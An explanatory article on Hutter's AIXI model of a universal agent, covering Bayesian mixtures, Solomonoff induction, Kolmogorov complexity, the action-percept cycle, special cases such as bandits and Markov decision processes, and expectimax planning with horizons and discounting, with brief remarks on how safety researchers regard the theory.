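# The Agent-Environment Interaction Cycle and AIXI, the Idealised Universal Agent

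## Background: prediction, programs and the idea of an ideal agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on a world and receives something back from it. The standard mathematical model divides this interaction into cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action, such as moving a limb or making a chess move, and the environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns a percept. The percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the agent that collects the most reward on average across all the environments that a computer program could describe, with more weight given to environments that have shorter programs. AIXI exists only as a definition, since no computer, however large, could carry out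 the calculation that determines its actions.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on machine intelligence beyond the human level, points out that AIXI is best only on average. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the same weighting of environments, but AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. A program written for chess alone can beat AIXI at chess while AIXI is still working out the rules, but that program will fail at nearly everything else.

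### What an idealised model is for

In a 1950 paper, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described how to play perfect chess by following every legal line of play to its end and choosing the move that leads to the best result against the best replies. The search is finite, because a game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real machine could complete it. Shannon then described weaker procedures that a real machine could run. The wiki entry *unbounded analysis* on the Alignment Forum, a forum for AI safety research, uses his paper as its central example of an "unbounded solution", a procedure that solves a problem only with unlimited computing power.

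Shannon had the advantage that the rules of chess were already written down. Hutter (2005), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but leave driving a car or surviving in nature as hard as before, because those problems are hard even to define well. He offers AIXI as the missing definition and as a gold standard for practical programs to approach, much as chess programs approach minimax, the full search that Shannon described. Genewein and colleagues prefer to compare AIXI with thermodynamics, the physics of heat, which limits the work any engine can get from its fuel but does not provide a design for a combustion engine.

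Both comparisons make the model look slightly better than it is. Shannon's search would finish on a big enough computer, but no finite amount of computing can complete AIXI's calculation, which runs over infinitely many programs, some of which never stop. An engineer who starts from a frictionless engine can add friction later as a correction, but critics and defenders of AIXI disagree about whether what it leaves out can be added in the same way or is part of what an agent is. Yudkowsky and Muhia's wiki entry *AIXI*, last revised in 2017, calls Hutter's agent "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", meaning that it is unrealistic but that students must be able to picture it before harder cases make sense.

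### Weighing rival hypotheses

AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it holds many hypotheses and uses Bayes' rule to update the weight, or confidence, it gives each one. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

Suppose someone draws a coin from a bag in which nine coins in ten are fair and one in ten has heads on both sides. Three tosses come up heads. Each hypothesis about the coin has its initial weight multiplied by the probability of three heads under that hypothesis, which gives 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125 for the fair coin and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the two-headed coin. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.53 and 0.47. The probability of another head is the weighted average of the two predictions, about 0.74. A single tail would permanently reduce the two-headed coin's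 weight to zero.

In symbols, if x is the data so far, w(ν) the starting weight (the prior) of a hypothesis ν, and ν(x) the probability that ν gives to x, then

w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x), where ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over all hypotheses ν.

The weighted average ξ is called the mixture, and it is itself a predictor. Its weakness is that it gives no weight to hypotheses the prior omits. The prior in the example omits a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and no run of tosses will ever change that hypothesis's weight from zero. AIXI addresses this by including every hypothesis that a program could describe.

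### Programs and their lengths

The theory uses Turing machines to make "a program could describe" exact. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer in which a finite table of rules controls a head that reads and writes symbols, one at a time, on an unlimited tape. A very simple one writes 0 and 1 alternately forever. A universal Turing machine takes in a description of any other machine and then behaves like that machine, much as a laptop can emulate an old games console. The version used here is monotone, meaning that it writes its output from left to right and never takes a symbol back. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), for instance, fixes one universal monotone machine as its reference computer. It defines universality using a list of all monotone machines, and a program can generate that list.

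One conjecture holds that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. If it is true, the environments AIXI considers include every one that could physically exist, our own world among them. Genewein and colleagues describe the conjecture as widely but not universally accepted, and note that the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may require physics that cannot be computed.

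The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes the universal machine print x and stop. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. K depends on the choice of universal machine, but only up to a constant, because a program for one machine runs on another once we add an interpreter of fixed length. This constant often drops out of long-run results, but it can matter when a learner has little data.

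No program computes K. Finding K(x) would require running every program shorter than the best one known to see whether any prints x, but some of those programs will run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for identifying which ones. A search can therefore find shorter and shorter programs for x, but it cannot prove that the latest is the shortest.

### Approximation without a guarantee

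A function that no program computes may still be approximated in successive steps, and the theory classifies functions by how well they can be approximated. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) defines these classes using a computable function φ(x, k), which gives the k-th guess at the value f(x).

A function f is lower semicomputable if there is a computable function φ(x, k) whose values never decrease as k grows and converge to f(x). An example is the function that is 1 for a program that eventually stops and 0 for one that doesn't. We can approximate it by running the program for k steps and answering 1 if it has stopped and 0 if it is still running. The answer never decreases as k grows and is eventually correct, but while it is 0, there is no general way to tell whether it is final.

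A function is limit computable if the guesses converge to f(x), whether they rise or fall along the way. Every lower semicomputable function is therefore limit computable, but some limit computable functions are not lower semicomputable. One is the reverse of the earlier example, a function that is 1 for a program that never stops and 0 for one that does. The guess starts at 1 and falls to 0 if the program stops. If there were also a method whose guesses only rise to the right value, running it alongside the one whose guesses only fall would determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. The function 2^(−K(x)), which is large for simple strings and small for complex ones, is lower semicomputable because each shorter program found for x raises the estimate.

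### Probability that goes missing

Programs that stall also cause a problem for probabilities. For example, a machine might read random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. If the first bit is 0, the machine prints 0 forever. If the first bit is 1, it prints a 1 and reads a second bit. If the second bit is 0, it keeps printing 1s, and if the second bit is 1, it loops forever and prints nothing more. The output begins with 1 with probability 1/2, but it begins with 11 with probability only 1/4 and never begins with 10. In the remaining quarter of cases, the output stops after the first 1.

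A semimeasure is a function that allows for such gaps. It gives every finite string x a number ν(x) of zero or more, at most 1 for the empty string, such that

ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xa), summed over all symbols a that could come next,

where xa is x followed by a. If the two sides are equal for every x, and the empty string has probability 1, then ν is an ordinary probability measure. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter, gives the usual repair, Solomonoff normalisation, which shares the missing probability among the surviving continuations in proportion to their size. In the example, 11 would then have probability 1/2.

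The hypotheses in this theory are the lower semicomputable semimeasures, whose probabilities can sum to less than one because some machines stall. Admitting only proper measures would require a program that lists exactly the machines that print for ever. Nobody can write one, because it would have to recognise the machines that stall, but a program can list all the machines, including those that stall.

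### From Solomonoff's predictor to Hutter's agent

Ray Solomonoff published his theory of prediction in 1964. Let a universal monotone machine read random bits, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. Then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits, each program counting only up to the last bit it needs to print x. The term 2^(−|p|) is simply the chance that |p| tosses of a fair coin spell out p. The predicted probability that symbol a follows x is M(xa) / M(x). As *On the Computability of AIXI* sets out, M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure but neither computable nor a measure, and it has an equivalent form as a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice of weights to two old maxims: Epicurus taught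 that one should discard no hypothesis that fits the facts, and Ockham would have selected the simplest.

M predicts well because it is a mixture that includes the true hypothesis μ. If μ has weight w, the mixture gives every string x a probability of at least w · μ(x), since the other terms of the sum are not negative. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the standard name for this relation, domination. If the weight is 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the mixture needs at most K(μ) more bits to encode a sequence of any length than a predictor that used μ from the start. The total extra loss is therefore finite, so the errors must on average shrink toward zero.

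Solomonoff also proved that a predictor that succeeds in all computable worlds cannot itself be computable. For any computable predictor, one can write a short program that runs the predictor and prints whichever bit it forecast as less likely. That program is itself a computable world, and the predictor is wrong in it at every step.

Andrei Kolmogorov proposed the length of the shortest program as a measure of information in 1965, and Gregory Chaitin developed similar ideas around the same time. Together with Solomonoff's work, this became algorithmic information theory. It dealt with predicting sequences that the predictor does not affect, whereas an agent's actions change what happens next. In April 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined Solomonoff's prediction with decision theory, the theory of choosing actions by their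 expected results. Decision theory already defined the best policy for an agent that knows the true probabilities μ of its environment, and Hutter wrote that there was "nothing remarkable or new" in this part. His contribution was to extend Solomonoff's mixture ξ to environments that respond to actions and use it in place of the unknown μ. He called the result AIξ, which later became AIXI. He acknowledged "certain difficulties" in proving rigorously in which sense the agent was optimal.

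Hutter's 2005 book gave the theory its full treatment. Hutter still offers a prize of 100 to 500 euros for proving bounds on how much reward AIXI collects within a finite time, which he calls one of the core open questions about AIXI. Hutter, Quarel and Catt describe their 2024 textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, as both a prequel and a sequel to the 2005 book, with a gentler introduction to the mathematics and two decades of later results.

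### How researchers regard the theory now

*From AGI to ASI*, first published in June 2026, describes the framework as today's best understanding of machine intelligence in the limit. Two of its fourteen authors, Hutter and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, have worked on the theory themselves, and Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on it. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the theory arguably has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in our world.

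A fellow author, Cole Wyeth, now directs AIXI Labs, a small non-profit in London with Hutter as its research director. In July 2026, AIXI Labs announced that it would use variants of AIXI to study the risks of superintelligent systems and test possible safeguards on real systems. Its founders believe that learning agents with long horizons approach some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, but concede that nobody has yet made this claim rigorous. A reader replied to the announcement that one can define such a sequence of agents in theory, but that there is little reason to expect systems trained by today's methods to approach AIXI in this way.

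AIXI is viewed less favourably in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that asks what beliefs, goals and choices are for a reasoner in the physical world. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth (2026) reports that researchers there often use AIXI as a "negative example", while he finds more sympathy for it in machine learning. He warns that his own career may bias him in its favour. AIXI does its reasoning outside the world it reasons about, and Yudkowsky (2015) had already made it a standard illustration of this problem, called the Cartesian boundary problem after Descartes' division of mind from matter. Wyeth replies that nearly all theory idealises and that an idealisation should be judged by whether it is useful.

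The objection has also led to changes in the theory itself. The class of environments that AIXI considers does not include any that contain AIXI itself or a second AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than anything in the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on Hutter's framework and widens the class to include such environments.

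## The cycle of actions and percepts

The class of environments AIXI considers depends on an exact definition of an environment, which comes from a rule for how the agent and environment take turns. Hutter stated this rule in his 2000 paper as "the cybernetic or agent model", and later authors have changed little except the symbols.

The set A of actions, the set O of observations and the set R of rewards are all finite, and each reward is a number between 0 and 1. A percept e = (o, r) consists of an observation and a reward, and E is the set of all percepts. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, argues that finite sets are reasonable because an agent takes in and gives out only a finite amount of information at each step. Finite sets, bounded rewards and a discount that keeps the total reward finite together guarantee that a best policy exists. The range from 0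 to 1 is mostly a convention, since multiplying all rewards by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that the environment's probabilities sum to one.

Let h_t be the history at the start of cycle t, so h_1 is empty and h_3 is a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2. Cycle t then runs as follows.

1. The agent reads h_t, and its policy π gives every action a a probability π(a | h_t).
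2. The agent draws one action a_t with those probabilities and emits it.
3. The environment reads h_t and a_t, and its rule ν gives every percept e a probability ν(e | h_t a_t).
4. The environment draws one percept e_t = (o_t, r_t) with those probabilities and emits it.
5. The history grows to h_(t+1) = h_t a_t e_t, and the next cycle begins.

A policy is deterministic if, for each history, it assigns probability 1 to one action. The number of possible histories grows quickly. With only two actions and two percepts, each cycle can go four ways, so there are more than a million possible histories after ten cycles.

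### The probability of a history

The probability of any sequence is the probability of its first symbol, times that of the second given the first, and so on. In a history the symbols come alternately from the agent and from the environment, so the factors alternate too:

Pr(a_1 e_1 ... a_t e_t) = π(a_1 | h_1) · ν(e_1 | h_1 a_1) · ... · π(a_t | h_t) · ν(e_t | h_t a_t).

Write e_1:t for e_1 ... e_t and a_1:t for a_1 ... a_t, and collect the environment's factors under one name:

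ν(e_1:t || a_1:t) = ν(e_1 | h_1 a_1) · ν(e_2 | h_2 a_2) · ... · ν(e_t | h_t a_t).

This is the probability that the environment returns the percepts e_1:t if the agent's actions are a_1:t. Similarly, the product of the agent's factors is π(a_1:t || e_1:t−1), and multiplying these two probabilities gives the probability of the history. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* writes ν^π for the resulting distribution over histories. Replacing one policy with another changes only the agent's part of the product, so different agents can be compared by the rewards they receive in the same environment.

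### Two machines and two tapes

When nothing is random, the agent and the environment can both be ordinary programs. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* models them as two Turing machines, p for the agent and q for the environment, which share two tapes and each have a private work tape. In every cycle, p writes an action on one shared tape, q reads it and writes a percept on the other, and p reads the percept. Neither machine reads a symbol before the other has written it, and machines that keep to this order are called chronological.

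Seen from outside, the environment is a function q that turns a string of actions into an equally long string of percepts, q(a_1:t) = e_1:t. Its work tape holds everything the agent does not see directly, such as the cards in an opponent's hand, and the agent can learn about this hidden state only from its effect on the percepts. The agent p and the environment q together determine the entire history.

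Apart from the reward, the picture is symmetrical, and without labels nobody could tell which machine is the agent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a practical reason for attaching the reward to the percepts: humans will eventually be part of the environment, and they want to tell the machine what is good and bad rather than have it tell them. An environment may still learn from the agent's actions, but the model doesn't require this.

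Chance enters through a probability w(q) for each machine q. The probability of the percepts is then the total weight of the machines that would have produced them:

ν(e_1:t || a_1:t) = Σ w(q), summed over the machines q with q(a_1:t) = e_1:t.

The formula allows two readings. The world may really be random, or it may be deterministic while the agent does not know which deterministic world it is in. Both readings give the same numbers, so the theory does not depend on which is correct.

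### The chronological condition

A function that takes a whole sequence of actions as its input could, in principle, let the first percept depend on the tenth action. The chronological condition rules this out. As *On the Computability of AIXI* puts it formally, if two infinite action sequences agree in their first t actions, ν must give every percept string e_1:t the same probability under both. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, write the condition as a sum:

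Σ ν(e_1:t || a_1:t) = ν(e_1:t−1 || a_1:t−1), summed over all percepts e_t, for every action a_t.

Summing ν(e_1:t || a_1:t) over all possible values of e_t gives ν(e_1:t−1 || a_1:t−1), which does not depend on a_t. The agent's action in cycle t therefore cannot change the probability of earlier percepts. Dividing ν(e_1:t || a_1:t) by ν(e_1:t−1 || a_1:t−1), when the divisor is not zero, gives the probability of e_t given the earlier percepts and the actions so far. Veness and colleagues use this definition for both the true environment and the agent's model of it. A mixture of environments also satisfies the definition, so an agent can plan with a mixture just as it would with a known environment.

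For machines that stall, the equals sign becomes "at most", and a function ν that satisfies this condition is called a chronological semimeasure. The amount of probability lost may depend on a_t, since a program can loop forever after one action and output the next percept after another. Either way, the percepts already on the tape do not change. AIXI's class consists of the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures.

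### An environment that repeats the agent's bit

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* contains an environment about as simple as one can be. The agent sends a bit, and the same bit comes back as the reward, with no observation besides. Suppose now that the line is noisy and the bit comes back correctly with probability 0.9, independently in each cycle. Over two cycles, ν(e_1:2 || a_1:2) takes these values:

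| Actions a_1 a_2 | Percepts 00 | Percepts 01 | Percepts 10 | Percepts 11 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 01 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1 |

Every row contains the same four numbers because they are the weights of four deterministic machines. One machine never errs (0.81), one errs only in the first cycle (0.09), one errs only in the second (0.09), and one errs in both (0.01).

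The chronological condition holds because the second action does not affect the probability of the first percept. The first percept is 0 with probability 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9 under actions 00, and with probability 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9 under actions 01. An environment that returned the second action as its first percept would violate the condition.

Each row sums to 1, so the table sums to 4. A joint distribution over actions and percepts would sum to 1 over all sixteen cells, so ν is not a joint distribution. It is not even a semimeasure over whole histories, because its value is 1 before anything happens and still 1 after each of the actions 0 and 1, so the two continuations together have twice the value of the history they continue. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* locates the problem at the positions in the history that belong to actions.

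The policy is missing. An agent that tosses a fair coin for each action gives every row a weight of 1/4, and the sixteen weighted cells sum to 1. An agent that starts with 1 and then repeats the last bit it received can produce only four histories. In the order a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2, they are 1111 with probability 0.81, 1110 with 0.09, 1000 with 0.09 and 1001 with 0.01. These probabilities also sum to 1.

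The copying agent also shows why the notation has a double bar. Someone who knows its policy and sees that its second action was 0 can be certain that the first percept was 0, so the ordinary conditional probability of e_1 = 1, given the actions 10, is zero. In the table, however, the row for those actions gives e_1 = 1 a probability of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. The probabilities differ because under the single bar the second action is evidence about what came before it, whereas under the double bar the actions are set from outside and only the percepts are evidence.

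### Why actions are inputs

To choose an action, an agent needs to know what would follow from each action it could take, including those it will reject. A joint distribution over actions and percepts can fail to provide this. If the agent always sends 1, every history containing the action 0 has probability zero, so the conditional probability of a percept after a 0 is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The environment ν still specifies this probability, because its rule for responding to a 0 does not depend on whether the agent ever sends one.

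Hutter noted in 2000 that his agent does not reduce exactly to Solomonoff's predictor when the task is only to predict. One reason he gives is that the mixture ξ treats actions as inputs, assigning probabilities to percepts but not to actions. He also counts this among the reasons it is hard to prove how well the agent performs.

### Familiar problems as special cases

The definition of ν allows the next percept to depend on all previous actions and percepts. Most problems that researchers study in practice restrict this dependence.

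In sequence prediction, the action is a guess at the next symbol, the observation is the actual symbol, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. The guesses do not affect the symbols, so the probability of o_t depends only on the earlier observations. Hutter calls such problems passive and contrasts them with active ones such as games and optimisation. In function minimisation, for instance, the agent names a point and receives the value of an unknown function there, with a limited number of tries. Each try determines what the agent will know at the next, and Hutter finds that an agent that simply aims for the lowest value in every cycle fails.

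In a bandit problem, each percept depends on the current action but not on the history, so ν(e_t | h_t a_t) = ν(e_t | a_t). The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The agent chooses from a row of them and observes only the payout. The noisy line is a bandit with two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An agent that does not know these odds must still decide how long to keep trying the arm that looks worse, which Leike describes as the basic difficulty of reinforcement learning in its simplest form.

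A Markov decision process lets the past matter through the latest observation alone:

ν(e_t | h_t a_t) = ν(e_t | o_(t−1) a_t).

In a Markov decision process, the most recent observation is called the state, because it contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. Leike gives the example of Atari 2600 video games. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, but most of the games become Markov decision processes if each percept combines the last four frames. A bandit is a Markov decision process with only one state.

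Often the state exists but the agent cannot see it, as in a card game. In a partially observable Markov decision process, a hidden state s_k changes with probability ν'(s_k | s_(k−1), a_k) and then produces a percept with probability ν''(e_k | s_k). Summing over all the paths the hidden state might have taken gives the environment:

ν(e_1:t || a_1:t) = Σ ν'(s_1 | s_0, a_1) · ν''(e_1 | s_1) · ... · ν'(s_t | s_(t−1), a_t) · ν''(e_t | s_t).

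Researchers usually take the set of hidden states to be finite. Leike points out that without this limit, the hidden-state form covers every environment, because the whole history can serve as the state.

Repeated games divide the cycles into episodes. If the agent plays chess repeatedly against an opponent who starts each game afresh, ν is a product with one factor per game, each depending only on that game's moves. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows that the best move then depends only on the current game, and that the horizon has no effect once it is longer than a game. If the opponent remembers earlier games, ν no longer factors this way. Such an opponent is still an environment in the general sense, because an environment's percepts may depend on the whole history.

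### Dropping the Markov assumption

The general model covers all these problems, but the methods that solve the smaller ones do not carry over to it. An algorithm for a Markov decision process typically learns by returning to each state many times and averaging what follows. In the general model, only the full history is certain to contain everything relevant from the past, so the history has to serve as the state. Because each cycle makes the history longer, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes: "Every state occurs at most once in the lifetime of the system."

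Leike quotes a result by Auer and colleagues on regret, the reward an agent forgoes by not following the best policy from the start. In a Markov decision process where every state remains reachable, regret after t steps grows no faster than d · S · √(A · t), apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and d the average number of steps needed to get from one state to any other. If whole histories serve as states, the bound no longer limits regret, because S grows without limit and d is infinite, since no sequence of actions leads from a longer history back to a shorter one.

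According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, there is no obvious measure of similarity that would work for grouping histories into states in every environment. Histories also contain little repetition. The paper gives the example of an agent at least as complex as a human being, which perceives through a video camera, exchanges about 2^16 bits with its environment in each cycle and lives for 2^32 cycles. There are 2^65536 possible pairs of action and percept, so almost all never occur and few occur twice. AIXI avoids the problem by learning about hypotheses instead of states. A hypothesis applies to every cycle, so AIXI can use each new percept to test it, even if nothing like that percept has come before.

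The general model allows traps, in which one wrong action can end all reward for good. Theorists commonly rule out traps in Markov decision processes by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) consider an agent that knows only that its environment belongs to a countable family. They give sufficient conditions on the family for the agent to obtain, in the long run, as much reward as the best policy for the true environment. Some condition is necessary because a family may contain just two environments, one where choosing action 0 first is fatal and one where choosing action 1 first is fatal. An agent that must choose between these actions cannot be sure of surviving the first cycle.

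Leike argues that this drawback is worth accepting because the Markov assumption requires the agent to be more powerful than its environment. A learning agent acts on its whole experience, so it is not Markov. If the environment contains another learner, the latest observation no longer contains all the information the agent needs.

### Several agents, one personal environment each

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the cycle to any number of agents. In each cycle, all the agents act at once, without seeing each other's current actions. A shared environment then receives all the actions and sends each agent its own percept, which may or may not reveal what the others did. Each agent's policy depends only on that agent's history.

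From the position of a single agent, everyone else is part of what lies at the other end of the tapes. With two agents, write ν for the shared environment, π² for the second agent's policy, and mark actions and percepts with the number of the agent they belong to. The first agent's personal environment is

ν¹(e¹_1:t || a¹_1:t) = Σ ν(e¹_1:t, e²_1:t || a¹_1:t, a²_1:t) · π²(a²_1:t || e²_1:t−1),

summed over everything the second agent might have done and perceived. The sum removes what the first agent cannot see. What remains takes one agent's actions and gives probabilities for one agent's percepts, so it is an environment like any other.

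In one repeated game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, then see the other's choice and their own payoff. If the second player cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the first player's previous choice, the first player's personal environment, ν¹, is a short rule. The observation is "cooperate" in cycle 1 and the first player's action from the previous cycle in every later cycle, and the payoff follows from the two players' current choices. Nothing in this rule indicates that another player is involved, and a simple program that followed it would give the first player the same ν¹.

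The reduction still works if the second agent learns, because its policy already specifies what it will do after every possible history, including the effects of anything it has learned. To the first agent, the environment's behaviour seems to change over time, but ν¹ is one fixed function of the history. The first agent's class of environments may still not contain ν¹, as happens with AIXI's class when the second agent is another AIXI.

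### What the cycle assumes

The definitions build in a good deal that is not true of a machine standing in a room. Six assumptions matter most.

1. The channels are fixed. The sets A and E stay the same from the first cycle to the last, and nothing passes between the two sides except their members. The agent's work tape is closed to the environment, so no one can read its plans from its memory, and the heat or noise of its computing has no effect on anything.

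2. The environment waits while the agent thinks. The machine q cannot move until p has written its action, however long that takes. A policy that needs a century for each move produces the same history, with the same probability, as one that answers at once. One can add an action that means "do nothing" and let the world move on in the meantime, but choosing that action is free as well.

3. The agent remembers everything. A policy takes the entire history as its argument, and Hutter, in his overview of 2012, credits AIXI with perfect memory. At the illustrative 2^16 bits per cycle, the record reaches about 137 gigabytes after 2^24 cycles and goes on growing, yet the model has no place for a limit on storage or for errors in the record.

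4. Nothing in the environment can alter the policy. Percepts change which action the agent takes, because the history is the policy's input, but the rule π itself stays fixed. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* compares this to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is computing the player.

5. The reward arrives as part of the percept. It is a number that the environment sends, on the same tape as the observation. The agent has no independent access to whatever the number was meant to measure, and an event that sets r_t to 1 by accident counts for as much as the success for which someone intended it.

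6. The interaction goes on. A policy supplies an action for every history, so there is always a next move to make. Where the theory gives the agent a finite lifetime, it is a number of cycles fixed beforehand, not an ending that the agent's actions could bring nearer or put off. A semimeasure does allow the percepts to stop, but only as missing probability: no percept in E means that the agent has come to an end.

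## Choosing actions when the environment is known

An agent that knows its environment μ knows the probability of every percept after every history and action. It may still be unable to predict the next percept with certainty, because μ can include dice or an opponent's hidden cards. But it has no rules left to learn, so it only has to plan. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses the name AIμ for the agent that plans perfectly. AIXI plans in the same way, with its mixture ξ in place of μ.

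### Value with a finite lifetime

Suppose the agent acts for m cycles and rewards after cycle m do not count. After a history h_t, a deterministic policy π fixes the action a_k = π(h_k) in every remaining cycle k. The value of π is the expected sum of the remaining rewards:

When the environment μ is known, the value of a policy π after history h_t is the expected sum of rewards from step t to step m:

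V^π(h_t) = Σ (r_t + ... + r_m) · μ(e_t | h_t a_t) · ... · μ(e_m | h_m a_m),

where the sum is over all percepts e_t, ..., e_m and π chooses the actions.

AIμ follows a policy that has the highest value of all policies at the start, when the history is empty. Such a policy exists because policies can differ in only finitely many ways over the first m cycles.

A recursion finds the best policy without listing them all. The value of any policy splits into the reward of the current cycle and the value of what follows:

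V^π(h_t) = Σ μ(e_t | h_t a_t) · [r_t + V^π(h_t a_t e_t)], summed over e_t.

Different percepts lead to different histories, and a policy can choose its action after one history without restricting its choice after another. The best policy therefore makes the best choice after each percept separately. If V* is the highest value that any policy achieves, then

V*(h_t) = max Σ μ(e | h_t a) · [r + V*(h_t a e)],

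with the maximum over actions a, the sum over percepts e = (o, r), and V* = 0 once cycle m is over. The calculation starts from the last cycle and works backwards, and in each cycle AIμ takes an action that attains the maximum. Substituting the equation into itself until cycle m gives

V*(h_t) = max Σ max Σ ... max Σ (r_t + ... + r_m) · μ(e_t | h_t a_t) · ... · μ(e_m | h_m a_m),

where the maxima run over a_t, ..., a_m and the sums over e_t, ..., e_m, in order of time. This alternation of expectations and maxima has the name expectimax.

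### A game with two buttons

An agent has two buttons, S (safe) and I (informative). Pressing S always gives a reward of 0.4. The first press of I gives no reward and turns on a light, which is green or red with probability 1/2 each. After a green light, every further press of I gives a reward of 1, and after a red light it gives 0. The agent knows all of this but cannot predict which colour will appear.

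Once the light is on, the best choice is to press I after green and S after red. Before that, the recursion gives the following values.

- With one cycle left, S is worth 0.4 and I is worth 0, so the agent presses S.
- With two cycles left, S is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Pressing I earns nothing now, then 1 after green or 0.4 after red, so I is worth 0 + 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0.4 = 0.7. The agent presses S.
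- With three cycles left, S is worth 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. Pressing I leads to two cycles at 1 each or two at 0.4 each, so I is worth 0 + 1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 0.8 = 1.4. The agent presses I.

With n cycles left, pressing I first gives an expected total reward of 0.7 · (n − 1), and it is the better first press when n is at least 3. The agent gives up 0.4 in the current cycle to learn something that raises its expected reward in each later cycle from 0.4 to 0.7. AIμ presses I because doing so raises its expected total reward, not because it has a special drive to explore.

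### Why the maxima stand inside the sums

The agent chooses its second press after seeing the light, so the maximum over the second action must be inside the sum over the first percept. Moving it outside the sum would mean the agent had to choose that press before seeing the light.

If all the maxima came first, the agent would have to choose its three presses in advance. The best choice would be SSS, worth 1.2. III would be worth only 1, because the agent could not switch to S after a red light. If all the sums came first, the agent would know the colour before its first press. It would choose III for green, worth 2, and SSS for red, worth 1.2, for an average of 1.6. The correct value, 1.4, lies between these because the agent can use each percept as soon as it arrives but no earlier.

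### How far ahead to look

The best first action depends on the horizon, the number of cycles whose rewards count. If the lifetime m is known, the obvious choice is to maximise the sum of rewards up to cycle m. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that people rarely know m in advance, since how long they run a system often depends on how well it performs.

Letting m grow without limit does not help, because the agent can end up postponing reward forever. Under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", the paper describes an agent that earns l days of holiday for every √l consecutive days of work, and only holidays bring reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With a longer lifetime, it is best to work for longer first, and in the limit the agent works forever and earns nothing. If the agent instead maximises its average reward over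 an infinite future, no finite stretch affects the average. In the two-button game, pressing S a thousand times before trying I would then count as no worse than trying I at once.

Another option is a moving window, in which the agent always plans for the next h cycles. Chess programs do something similar when they search to a fixed depth. In the two-button game, an agent with a window of two always compares 0.8 with 0.7, so it never presses I. Over 100 cycles it collects a total reward of 40, while AIμ with m = 100 has an expected total of 69.3.

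Discounting instead gives every reward a weight that shrinks over time. Let γ_t be the weight of the reward in cycle t, and let Γ_t = γ_t + γ_(t+1) + ... be the total weight from cycle t onwards, which must be finite. The value of a policy is then the expected value of

(γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + ...) / Γ_t,

and the recursion becomes

V*(h_t) = max Σ μ(e | h_t a) · [γ_t r + Γ_(t+1) V*(h_t a e)] / Γ_t.

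Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1. A fixed lifetime is the special case in which the weights are 1 up to cycle m and 0 afterwards.

The most common choice is geometric discounting, γ_t = γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. It suits an agent that survives each cycle with probability γ. In the two-button game, always pressing S then has value 0.4. Pressing I immediately has value 0.7γ, because the expected reward is 0.7 in every cycle after the first, and those cycles have a fraction γ of the total weight. The agent therefore presses I immediately if γ is above 4/7 (about 0.57) and never presses it if γ is lower.

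Geometric discounting has no final cycle, but it does have a time scale. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures it by the effective horizon, the number of upcoming cycles that together carry half of the remaining discount weight. For γ = 0.95 this is about 14 cycles. Leike allows any fraction in place of one half. With the same γ, 99 per cent of the weight falls within 90 cycles. Any fixed effective horizon is too short for some task. Hutter remarks that a horizon of five is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

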